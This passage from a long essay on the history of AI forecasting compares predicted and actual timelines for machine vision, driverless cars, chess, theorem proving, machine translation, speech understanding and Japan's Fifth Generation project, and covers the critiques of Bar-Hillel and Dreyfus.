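Errors at each stage carry over to the next. If five stages each handle 90% of scenes correctly and fail independently, the whole system handles only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of scenes correctly. The real systems probably did worse than this, because a shadow that causes an error in the edge-finder also causes errors in the stages that rely on it.

MIT researchers responded by using results from later stages to guide further checks by earlier ones. Griffith's system began with a conservative search that missed many lines but seldom reported false ones. It then used the shapes it had found to predict where lines were missing, and ran a slow, sensitive test only at those places. With tens of proposed lines to check instead of thousands, the system was more reliable for the same amount of computation.

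The method worked, but it undermined the 1966 plan. Papert had chosen the summer's task partly because people could work on its sub-problems independently. By 1970 he and Minsky had decided to remove the boundaries between the programs, because whether a faint line is an edge can depend on what the object is. Vision therefore drew on general knowledge about sleeves, picture frames and much else, and nobody knew how much a program would need. The plan had mainly misjudged the size and nature of the task, and adding students that August would not have corrected the error.

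### A car from Stanford to the freeway

In 1969 the Stanford laboratory applied the same ideas to driving, using a battery-powered cart with a television link to the computer and a radio link back. Under good conditions, a program by the student Rod Schmidt could steer the cart along a white line like those on some roads. McCarthy and colleagues told ARPA that within five years a car under computer control could drive, "with low reliability", from their laboratory to the Bayshore Freeway, with proper attention to the road, other cars, pedestrians, animals and traffic signals. They added that a reliable system at a reasonable cost would need extensive further development.

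The proposal lists only four people in the vehicle group: Les Earnest, who led it, Schmidt, Bruce Baumgart and Jack Buchanan. Working full time, they would have supplied 20 person-years over five years, but they also had other duties. The laboratory's request to ARPA gave no separate sum for the car, though it included $20,000 a year (about $180,000 today) for test equipment, mostly for vision and control. The grant would end in June 1971, three years before the end of the five-year forecast.

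The proposers were optimistic because a car has only a few controls (steering, brakes and accelerator) and a driver only has to ignore, avoid or wait for whatever is ahead. They also thought a program might steer round many obstacles without knowing exactly what they were. But they admitted that a road contains a far larger variety of objects than a table of blocks, and that changing light was a major unsolved problem. In the first year they aimed only to finish the programs that found lines and road edges, recognise one class of obstacle, such as cars, and test the result by driving the cart around the building.

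The five years ended in 1974 without the promised drive. In 1979 Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, got the cart to cross a room full of chairs on its own. It covered about 20 metres in roughly five hours, because the computer needed ten to fifteen minutes to plan each metre. The cart succeeded in avoiding obstacles, but the chairs stood still and there was no traffic.

In the 1980s DARPA returned to the problem with a much larger budget, and its Autonomous Land Vehicle followed roads. It later held a series of races, including the Urban Challenge of November 2007, in which six driverless vehicles completed a course of about 60 miles on a disused air base in California, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, so the result still did not fully match the Stanford forecast.

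The best match came in October 2010, about forty-one years after the five-year estimate, when Google revealed that its test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads, many of them around San Francisco Bay. An employee sat at the wheel to take over when necessary, which fits the "low reliability" that McCarthy and colleagues had allowed for.

A driverless service took another decade. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. This was later than several companies had promised for their own cars after 2015. In November 2025 Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. By then, a driverless car could take a passenger on the kind of trip the Stanford group had described.

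### Diodes and coffee at MIT

Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, still named the blocks world as one of the MIT laboratory's two main experimental settings, alongside children's stories. In a proposal to ARPA the following year, they promised to move to ordinary objects. They set out a series of practical tests as milestones and expected to pass each in less than three years.

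The main milestone was for the machine to repair a circuit board from instructions in ordinary English. A person would say that a diode, a small electronic part, was probably defective and was probably the third in the row on the left. The machine would then check the diode and replace it if necessary. To rule out easy solutions, Minsky and Papert specified that the computer would have no diagram of the board, the board would have no special marks to help the camera, and the person could use any wording that a human technician "not particularly smart" would understand. They said they were firmly committed to this test because they were sure it was "in the state of the art".

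Their own list of missing abilities suggests otherwise. The vision programs had to move beyond flat-sided blocks to parts with curves, stripes, highlights and shadows, and the mechanical hand needed similar improvements. The language program had to cope with words like "probably" and with a speaker who might be wrong. It would build on SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions and followed orders about a simulated table of blocks. In 1970 Minsky and Papert had warned that SHRDLU's best-known conversation used most of the program's small vocabulary, and that it would do less well if the person changed the subject.

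Another milestone was for a robot to make a cup of coffee. Minsky and Papert included a plan by Robert Woodham, who was developing the project. The cups, coffee pot, sugar cubes, cream and spoon would stand anywhere on a table within the arm's reach. After a short conversation about how the person wanted the coffee, the robot would choose a cup, pour, add any cream or sugar and stir. It would follow the rising dark edge of the liquid with a camera, and it had to notice if a cup had fallen over or was already full. People should also be able to add or remove cups while it worked. Woodham thought the existing vision system could "easily be modified" for these objects, but he planned to begin with flat-sided cups and pots.

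The proposal lists twelve projects in vision and manipulation, ten of them under one person's name. About a dozen people working for three years would supply about 36 person-years, not counting the language group. They made progress on parts of the problem. David Waltz, for example, showed that the geometry of flat-sided objects strongly limits what each line in a drawing can represent, and his work helped make shadows a source of information rather than a nuisance. But when the three years ended in 1976, they had not built a general robot for repairs or for making coffee.

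Robots have come closer to the coffee test than to the diode test. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its latest neural network could make espresso drinks on a professional coffee machine. This takes a long series of delicate movements, so in some respects it is harder than pouring from a pot. But Woodham's test also included adding cream and sugar to order while cups came and went. Factory machines have placed electronic parts at high speed for decades, but they normally work from known positions and don't have to find a suspect diode on an unfamiliar board from a vague spoken remark. By the end of 2025, no well-known demonstration had clearly met all of MIT's conditions.

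### Forecast spans and actual spans

The length of each delay depends on what counts as success. Papert's 1966 summer plan called for naming objects from a known vocabulary. In 1999, 33 years later, David Lowe published a program that found particular known objects in cluttered photographs, even when other things partly hid them. It relied on surface detail and would have struggled with a plain cup. If success requires the harder task of sorting ordinary photographs into a thousand categories, the goal took 46 years, until a neural network won a contest at that task by a wide margin in 2012.

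Researchers were much better at judging the next step in a setting they knew, such as the blocks world, than at judging how hard it would be to move from there to a kitchen or a road. McCarthy and colleagues hoped in 1969 that their robot arm would build "castles" from simple blocks by 1971, and by 1973 Minsky and Papert could report that machines had handled several blocks that partly hid one another.

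The actual spans below run from the date of each forecast to the first demonstration that roughly matches it. They measure elapsed time rather than labour, so they include years when few people were working on the goal.

| Forecast | Forecast span | Actual span | How "achieved" was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, Rosenblatt: a machine that recognises letters and other patterns | "About to" appear; no year in his article | About 18 years for reading | Kurzweil's 1976 machine read ordinary print aloud, by other methods |
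| July 1966, Papert: analyse plain, separate balls, bricks and cylinders | Under 1 month | At most about 4 years | By 1970 MIT's systems worked well on very simple objects in clean scenes |
| July 1966, Papert: name objects such as tools and cups | About 2 months for the summer's work; no separate date for naming | 33 or 46 years | Known objects in cluttered photographs (1999), or a thousand categories of object (2012) |
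| 1969, McCarthy and colleagues: drive unreliably from the laboratory to the freeway | 5 years | About 41 years | Google's cars drove on public streets and freeways with a person ready to take over (2010) |
| 1973, Minsky and Papert: replace a diode after an order in ordinary English | Under 3 years | More than 50 years | No clear demonstration under all the original conditions by the end of 2025 |
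| 1973, Minsky and Papert: make coffee to order | Under 3 years | About 52 years, in part | A robot made espresso drinks (2025), but without the full test of changing cups and added ingredients |

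## Chess, theorem proving and translation

Chess, logic and written language already consist of symbols, which suited symbolic AI. Programs for them needed no camera or mechanical arm, so they could skip the stages that had troubled the vision groups. The forecasts for these subjects were still off by decades, largely because methods that worked on small problems required far too much computation on large ones.

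### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan activities such as production and transport. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and described its content as joint work. Simon told his audience that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Muehlhauser). The two men admitted that computers had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). They expected heuristic programs to take on less structured ones, and they made four predictions for the next ten years.

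| Prediction | Position in 1967 | When and how far it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best program played like a modest club player | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion in a match: 40 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Programs had mostly proved known theorems again | 1996, for a known open problem: 39 years |
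| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | A few experimental pieces | In part by 1997: about 40 years |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | A small but growing minority | Never for most theories |

Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, which they had written with the programmer J.C. Shaw. To prove a statement q, the program worked backwards, looking for a known result of the form "p implies q" and then trying to prove p in the same way, until it reached something already established. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and one of its proofs was neater than theirs.

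The team invented programming languages in this period and used them to write a chess program and the General Problem Solver. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the General Problem Solver set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. Pamela McCorduck writes in the chapter *Allen Newell* of *This Could Be Important* that the early programs impressed people so much because a machine could now do some reasoning, which people had considered the glory of human intelligence since at least Aristotle.

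The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read the articles about the team's chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

Whether the second prediction has come true depends on what counts as "important", a word Simon and Newell did not define. The table's standard is that a program found the whole proof of a statement that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The Robbins problem meets this standard. The problem is whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1930s, and in 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory solved it after about eight days of searching. A looser standard would include the four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, for which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument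 and used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases.

A stricter standard would require a program to come up with the theorem as well as the proof, and experts to rank the result among the significant ones in its field. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the organisers already had solutions to those problems. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done so more or less on their own. The result was new but minor, and the systems had not come up with the question. On the stricter standard the prediction therefore came true in 2026 at the earliest, almost sixty years late, and the matter can't be settled until mathematicians have assessed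 that year's machine-made proofs.

The main evidence for the music prediction is David Cope's program EMI, which imitated the styles of famous composers. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook one of its pieces for Bach. This was only a partial success, because the audience was not a panel of critics and the piece owed much of its value to the composer it imitated.

The prediction about psychology was close to the two men's research. Newell spent much of his later career on what the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) calls the "limitations and inflexibilities" of the early programs, which stood in the way of a general theory of the mind. In the 1970s many psychologists began to describe memory and attention in terms borrowed from computing. This may satisfy the looser half of the prediction, but most theories never became programs.

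### Combinatorial explosion

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each. If a turn is one move by one player, the number of positions after n turns is roughly:

positions = 35ⁿ

This slightly overstates the total, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. Growth of this kind is a combinatorial explosion.

In 1957 Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM completed a program that examined about 2,400 lines of play in eight minutes on an IBM 704, or about five a second. At that speed, checking every possibility would have taken:

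| Turns ahead | Positions | Time at five positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 1,225 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | About 1.5 million | 3.5 days |
| 6 | About 1.8 billion | 12 years |
| 8 | About 2.3 trillion | 14,000 years |

With about 35 legal moves per turn, looking eight turns ahead instead of two means examining about 1.8 billion (35⁶) times as many sequences of moves. A computer that is 1,225 times faster can look only one more move ahead for each side in the same time. A game may last eighty turns, which gives about 10¹²³ possible sequences.

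This is why success on a small problem is a poor guide to how long a large one will take. Someone who watched a program search two turns ahead in four minutes would have no reason to suspect that eight turns would take 14,000 years, unless they knew how fast the number of possibilities grew. Adding a fixed percentage to the estimate would not help much, because the error grows with the size of the problem.

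Heuristics reduce the computation needed by cutting the number of choices. Bernstein's program considered only the seven most plausible moves at each turn, so four turns gave 7⁴ = 2,401 lines instead of 1.5 million. Eight turns would give about 5.8 million lines, which would take about 13 days at the same speed. But the risk of missing a good move grows with each turn. If the right move is among the seven 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the program keeps the right line through all eight turns only 0.95⁸ = 66% of the time.

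Programmers also found a safer way to reduce the search, called alpha-beta pruning. Once a program finds one strong reply to a move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this cuts the eight-turn search from 2.3 trillion positions to about three million, with no loss of accuracy. It roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look for the same effort, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with each turn.

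The Logic Theorist's problems were small in the same way. The theorems it tackled belong to propositional logic, in which each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false. Anyone can test such a theorem by checking every combination of true and false, and n letters have 2ⁿ combinations. A person can check the 8 combinations for three letters by hand, but forty letters have about a trillion. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic procedure to prove more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in a few minutes of computing. In remarks from 1963 that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon noted that many problems have no suitable procedure of this kind, and that finding one takes a deep understanding of the problem. The Logic Theorist had therefore done well in a part of mathematics that was unusually easy to mechanise.

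Simon and Newell knew about the combinatorial explosion and used heuristics to limit it. They wrongly assumed that heuristics good enough for short proofs would also be good enough for championship chess and new mathematics.

### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 the Scottish chess champion, David Levy, beat John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University, offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) puts the value of £500 at $1,250 at the time, which is about $12,000 today. A few weeks earlier Levy had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s, and he thought McCarthy did not realise how hard chess was.

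Others soon joined the bet. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that Seymour Papert first wanted to bet on five years. Levy said this would be unfair to Papert, who put £250 on ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped to write a chess program, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, with a side bet that he would have helped to develop the winning program. This brought the total to £1,250.

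The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978, against a program called Chess 4.7 that ran on a powerful computer in Minnesota. The program was good at short tactical sequences, but combinatorial explosion limited how far ahead it could search, so Levy made quiet moves whose purpose would only become clear much later. Levy (1978) described this as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He drew the first game after nearly losing it, and won the next two. In the fourth he tried to outcalculate the program in a sharp position and lost. He returned to his quiet strategy in the fifth game, and won it and the match, 3½–1½.

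Levy's score of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 150 points on the usual chess rating scale, although he thought the true gap was at least 200. McCarthy's forecast was wrong, but not absurdly wrong, since programs had improved from easy opponents to ones that could beat a master who took risks. In 1989 Deep Thought, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0, twenty-one years after the bet.

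A bet is better evidence than a quotation, mainly because both sides have to agree on an event and a deadline. At a 1961 panel discussion, also quoted by Muehlhauser, Marvin Minsky said he "should bet" that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had set no date, so nobody could ever have won the bet against him.

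McCarthy's £250 bet suggests that he meant his ten-year forecast seriously, because someone who cares only about the money will accept an even bet only if they think they have at least a 50% chance of winning. But reputation and the pleasure of an argument at a party may have mattered more to him than the money.

The Levy bet also had weaknesses. The parties never wrote down the terms, and the fourth game could have caused a dispute if the bet had been on a single game instead of a match. Kozdrowicki never paid. McCarthy did, but he told Levy he didn't mind losing, because he had expected the winning program to be intelligent, while the real progress had come from brute force, the examination of huge numbers of positions. So the bet settled when a program would beat Levy, but not whether McCarthy had understood what that would take.

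Levy's own forecasts were not always better. In 1973 he correctly predicted that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, but he wrongly dismissed a computer world champion as science fiction. By November 1978 he thought a program might be champion "within a decade or two", and Deep Blue beat Kasparov less than nineteen years later. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player.

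### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The linguist Paul Garvin had designed the language rules for the project, which was led by Léon Dostert of Georgetown University and Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. The system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, some only word stems or endings, according to Hutchins's reconstruction in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

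The rules let the program reverse two words, choose between two translations, or add or leave out a word. For instance, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*. The dictionary gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order.

The demonstration included more than sixty sentences, mostly short ones about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." There were no questions, negatives or sentences with two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The rules could use only neighbouring words. Hutchins judges that the system could have translated more chemistry sentences with the same patterns if it had a larger dictionary. But the designers had tailored the dictionary entries and codes to the sentences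 on general subjects, which the newspapers liked best.

Dostert admitted that no machine could yet turn a Russian book into an English one, but he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He also estimated that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported a similar figure for scientific and technical literature in general. His estimate allowed for 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. He assumed that most new words would behave like the old ones, which a test on hand-picked sentences could not show.

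The demonstration attracted money. Georgetown received about $400,000 from the Central Intelligence Agency over three years (about $5 million today) and later nearly $1.5 million (about $17 million today). Dostert's project grew to more than twenty researchers, who studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

Dostert's forecast failed because he misjudged the task, not because machine translation lacked money. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in 1952 the equivalent of about three people worldwide worked on it full time, at a cost of around $10,000 (about $125,000 today). By the end of 1958, he put the figures at 200 to 250 people and $3 million a year (about $35 million today). Dostert's five-year deadline passed in January 1959 without the promised systems, even though the field had some seventy times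 as many people as in 1952.

An official US committee concluded in 1966 that there was still no prospect of general scientific translation by machine. Canada began using a program to translate weather forecasts from English to French in 1977, twenty-three years after the demonstration, but the program handled only that narrow field and language pair. Good translation across many subjects and languages came only with neural networks in the second half of the 2010s, more than sixty years after the forecast.

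### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had been the first person to work on machine translation for more than half his time. After visiting most of the American research groups in late 1958, he concluded that they had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones". In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he tried to show that a machine could never match a good human translator on its own. In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and is happy when he finds it. The story includes this sentence:

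> "The box was in the pen."

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. A human reader picks the enclosure at once, because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. Neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies this fact, and reading more of the story would not help a machine without information about the sizes of objects. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the right choice.

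Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they could not give a translation machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also know an unlimited number of facts they have never memorised. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might be able to make such inferences, but nobody had proposed a serious scheme for getting it to make them when a person would.

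Bar-Hillel also explained why the researchers kept thinking they were nearly finished. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the versions, so the work looks almost done, but the last four words may depend on knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel compared this with the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last 20% of a task needs only a quarter of the effort that the first 80% took. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought that a few per cent might be impossible.

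Other researchers took the argument seriously. Anthony Oettinger, who led a translation group at Harvard, agreed with its main outlines (Oettinger, 1963). Bar-Hillel's practical advice was also sound for the computers of the day. He wanted human editors to choose between possible translations when a program couldn't.

For more than half a century the evidence largely supported Bar-Hillel. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of examples like his, such as asking what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. By 2019 neural networks answered about 90% of a standard set of such questions correctly. Modern language models also interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen correctly, but this proves little by itself because the example is famous and probably appears in their training data.

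The titles of reports from the annual Conference on Machine Translation show how quickly the position then changed. As listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), they described large language models as "not quite there yet" in 2023 and translation as "not solved yet" in 2024, then called for an end to "evaluating on easy test sets" in 2025. *REBEAL* (2026), which ranks human reference translations alongside machine ones, claims in its title that the human references are no longer the best. Automatic scores are weak evidence for such claims, and the organisers of the 2025 contest wrote in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that human evaluation "remains indispensable".

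Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world and that the last part of the task would take far more effort than the first. But he wrongly treated the absence of any known method as proof that none could exist. Neural networks later acquired much of the necessary knowledge from enormous quantities of text, without anyone writing the universal encyclopedia by hand. This took more computation than anyone could have obtained in 1960.

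### Hubert Dreyfus's critique

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965, two years before Simon and Newell's deadline. He saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with quick success on simple tasks followed by much slower progress and disappointment. He thought researchers were committing the first-step fallacy, and compared them to alchemists, who had enough success distilling one substance from another to believe they could make gold.

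Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not solve problems by running quickly through a list of possibilities. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before starting to calculate. A listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, often without noticing the ambiguity. People can also pick out what matters in a problem before they have examined everything, and they recognise a face without checking it against a list of features. Programs of the time had to use explicit rules and search instead, so they ran into combinatorial explosion as soon as the task grew.

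Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's critique weak but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. It explained why progress had slowed while others were still forecasting rapid gains. Later neural networks also fit Dreyfus's diagnosis, because they recognise faces and work out what words mean without rules written by a programmer.

Dreyfus was less reliable when he wrote about what a "digital computer" could never do. As Muehlhauser points out, Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, but he did not always say so. Neural networks also run on digital computers. He also underestimated what search could achieve on faster machines, which was how Deep Blue won at chess.

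The researchers' best-known reply to Dreyfus was a chess game. He had reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a new program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt. A newsletter for AI researchers reported the result with the joke that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. The following year Papert wrote a long rebuttal, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding both computers and the work he criticised.

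Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus showed that his description of chess programs was out of date within two years. It did not refute his main argument, because a program that could beat an amateur player was still far from the world championship that Simon and Newell had predicted for that year. Muehlhauser found that the field otherwise hardly responded to Dreyfus's critique, and often misrepresented it when it did.

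A funder in the 1960s would still have had trouble knowing which critics to believe. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicted with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems. Muehlhauser found this unpersuasive because Taube never explained why the theorem wouldn't also rule out human intelligence. Dreyfus had much better arguments, but he was a philosopher with an abrasive tone, writing about a field whose leading experts said he was wrong.

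## Programmes with larger budgets, 1971 to 1995

The researchers whom Dreyfus criticised could have answered that they had too little money, staff or computing power. If small budgets were the main cause of the missed dates, later groups with larger budgets should have come much closer to meeting their own. Four programmes that started between 1971 and 1984 allow a rough test.

| Programme | Planned period | Money | What the planners wanted |
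|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research (ARPA) | 1971–1976 | $15 million (about $120 million today) | A system that understands sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | Roughly $400 million spent (about $950 million today) | Very fast computers for logic, with uses such as translation |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | From 1983, about ten years | Roughly $1 billion spent (about $2.8 billion today) | A driverless vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a naval planning system |
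| Cyc (an industrial consortium) | 1984–1994 | Tens of millions of dollars, by an early estimate | The contents of a desk encyclopedia and the common sense behind them |

Strategic Computing spent an average of about $100 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 35 times what Project MAC spent on AI in the mid-1960s, although much of Strategic Computing's money went to chips and parallel computers.

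### Speech Understanding Research

In May 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended a five-year programme on connected speech, in which people talk without pausing between words. ARPA gave contracts to Carnegie Mellon University and two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and the System Development Corporation (SDC), according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, describes the targets and how his group at Carnegie Mellon tried to reach them:

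- The system had to accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within one task and an artificial grammar.
- It could get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences.
- It could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.
- It had to work within five years.

The error target applied to meaning, so a system that transcribed "a" as "the" but still found the right document would count as correct. The speed target was for a 100-MIPS computer to process a sentence in a few times as long as it took to say. A two-second sentence would need 600 million instructions, or six seconds on such a machine. The same sentence would take ten minutes on a 1-MIPS computer, which was closer to what AI laboratories had.

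Reddy called the plan highly ambitious, given "the almost total lack of experience" with such systems. But the people involved had worked in AI before. Newell had made the failed predictions for 1967 with Simon. The 1969 proposal in which McCarthy and colleagues forecast a computer-driven car within five years had also listed Reddy and two of his later collaborators, Lee Erman and Richard Neely, among its speech researchers.

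#### How Harpy searched

Carnegie Mellon's most successful system, Harpy, looked for the permitted sentence that best matched the sound. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the vocabulary and the pronunciations into a single network. Each path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence. A toy version might contain these paths:

- show or list → papers → by → Newell or Simon
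- show or list → papers → on → chess or speech

This network permits eight sentences. The program then replaces each word with its possible sequences of sounds, and allows for changes where words meet, such as the "t" in "list" nearly vanishing when someone says "list papers" quickly.

The computer divides a recording of speech into short segments and compares each one with stored sound patterns. It uses a method called beam search, which follows many possible sentences at once but keeps only the best match and those with scores close to it. Suppose each poor match adds penalty points, and the computer drops any sentence with over 12 points more than the best one. After the first word, "show" has 10 points and "list" has 25, so the computer drops every sentence that begins with "list". Two words later, "by" has 22 points and "on" has 40, which leaves only the two names to test. "Newell" finishes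 with 31 points and "Simon" with 38, so the computer chooses "Show papers by Newell".

The beam keeps the number of paths from growing exponentially, and the computer never has to go back and repeat work. But a cough over the first word can eliminate the right sentence for good. A wider beam makes this less likely, though it takes more computation.

The grammar also made recognition much easier by limiting which words could come next. Harpy's main task was document retrieval, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, of which the grammar allowed an average of about 33 at each point. The full vocabulary allows about 10¹⁵ five-word sequences, while 33 choices at each of five points give about 39 million. As a result, Harpy could understand only sentences already in its network. If someone asked for papers in an unexpected way, the closest permitted sentence it could choose might mean something else.

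#### The result and ARPA's response

Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated Harpy in September 1976. It misunderstood 5% of sentences, half the permitted rate, and needed about 28 million instructions per second of speech, less than a tenth of the allowance. Its weakest result was on the "many speakers" requirement, because the main test used only five people, and each first read about twenty sentences so that the researchers could adjust the system. In a separate test on spoken digits, Harpy got 2% of words wrong. When it used sound patterns that were not specific to one speaker, the error rate rose to 7% across twenty people, and to 11% over the telephone.

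Reddy described the programme as one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true "on time and within budget". He had led the winning group, so he was not a neutral judge, but his description is consistent with the numbers. The researchers could also see from the numbers how far they had to go. Their first system, Hearsay-I, got 69% of sentences wrong in 1972 across a range of tasks, and its successor, Dragon, got 51% wrong in 1974. Reddy counted 10 to 15 major design decisions, with 3 to 10 reasonable options for each, and thought there were between a million and a hundred million possible systems. His group therefore built several systems that it expected to throw away, and used each one to find the weakest part of the design.

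The other systems did much worse. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. BBN's system understood about 44% of its test sentences and SDC's about 24%, though their tasks differed. If ARPA had chosen only one of the companies, the programme would probably count as another failed forecast.

The researchers proposed a second five-year programme, but ARPA turned it down. Its reasons are less well documented than its targets. According to the usual account, given in Daniel Crevier's history of AI, ARPA had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, and its managers were disappointed with one limited to fixed sentence patterns. Harpy was also far from practical. Each sentence cost about $5 in computer time (nearly $30 today), and a 1-MIPS computer would take almost a minute to process a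 two-second sentence.

The study group had correctly estimated the effort needed for a demonstration, but a useful product needed much more. DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, and in 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx program, using a restricted grammar, recognised about 96% of words in a naval task with a thousand-word vocabulary, from speakers not included in its training data. Dictation software for ordinary continuous speech went on general sale in 1997, twenty-one years after Harpy.

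### The Fifth Generation project

By the early 1980s companies had begun to make money from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One such program, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 (about $120 million today), according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. He found that this second wave of hype was mainly about narrow commercial programs, not HLMI. The programs' success still gave governments reason to think that symbolic AI could do much more with better machines.

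Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its plan in 1981. The next year it opened a research institute in Tokyo, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi and staffed by researchers on loan from companies. The planners wanted computers whose basic operation was a logical inference instead of an arithmetic step. For instance, a computer given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent can apply a rule about grandparents to conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The computers would have many processors so that they could try different rules at the same time.

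The plan called for machines that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing computers. A translation system was to handle 100,000 words and translate with 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest. Other goals included understanding speech and pictures.

After ten years the institute had several parallel machines, and the fastest reached the lower end of the speed target. But none ran a general translation system of the planned quality, and the programme had largely dropped its projects on speech and pictures. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become much faster and cheaper, so few companies wanted special machines for logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

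Because of combinatorial explosion, a thousandfold increase in speed lets a search look only a little further ahead. Faster inference also cannot supply a fact that a translation program lacks, such as the size of Bar-Hillel's toy box. The planners had set a precise target for inferences per second but had little evidence about how many inferences or facts translation required.

Fuchi's defenders could cite new programming languages for parallel computers and a generation of trained researchers. A ten-year research project need not produce a commercial product, and these were real results, but they were much less than what the public had heard about in 1981.

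### Strategic Computing and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

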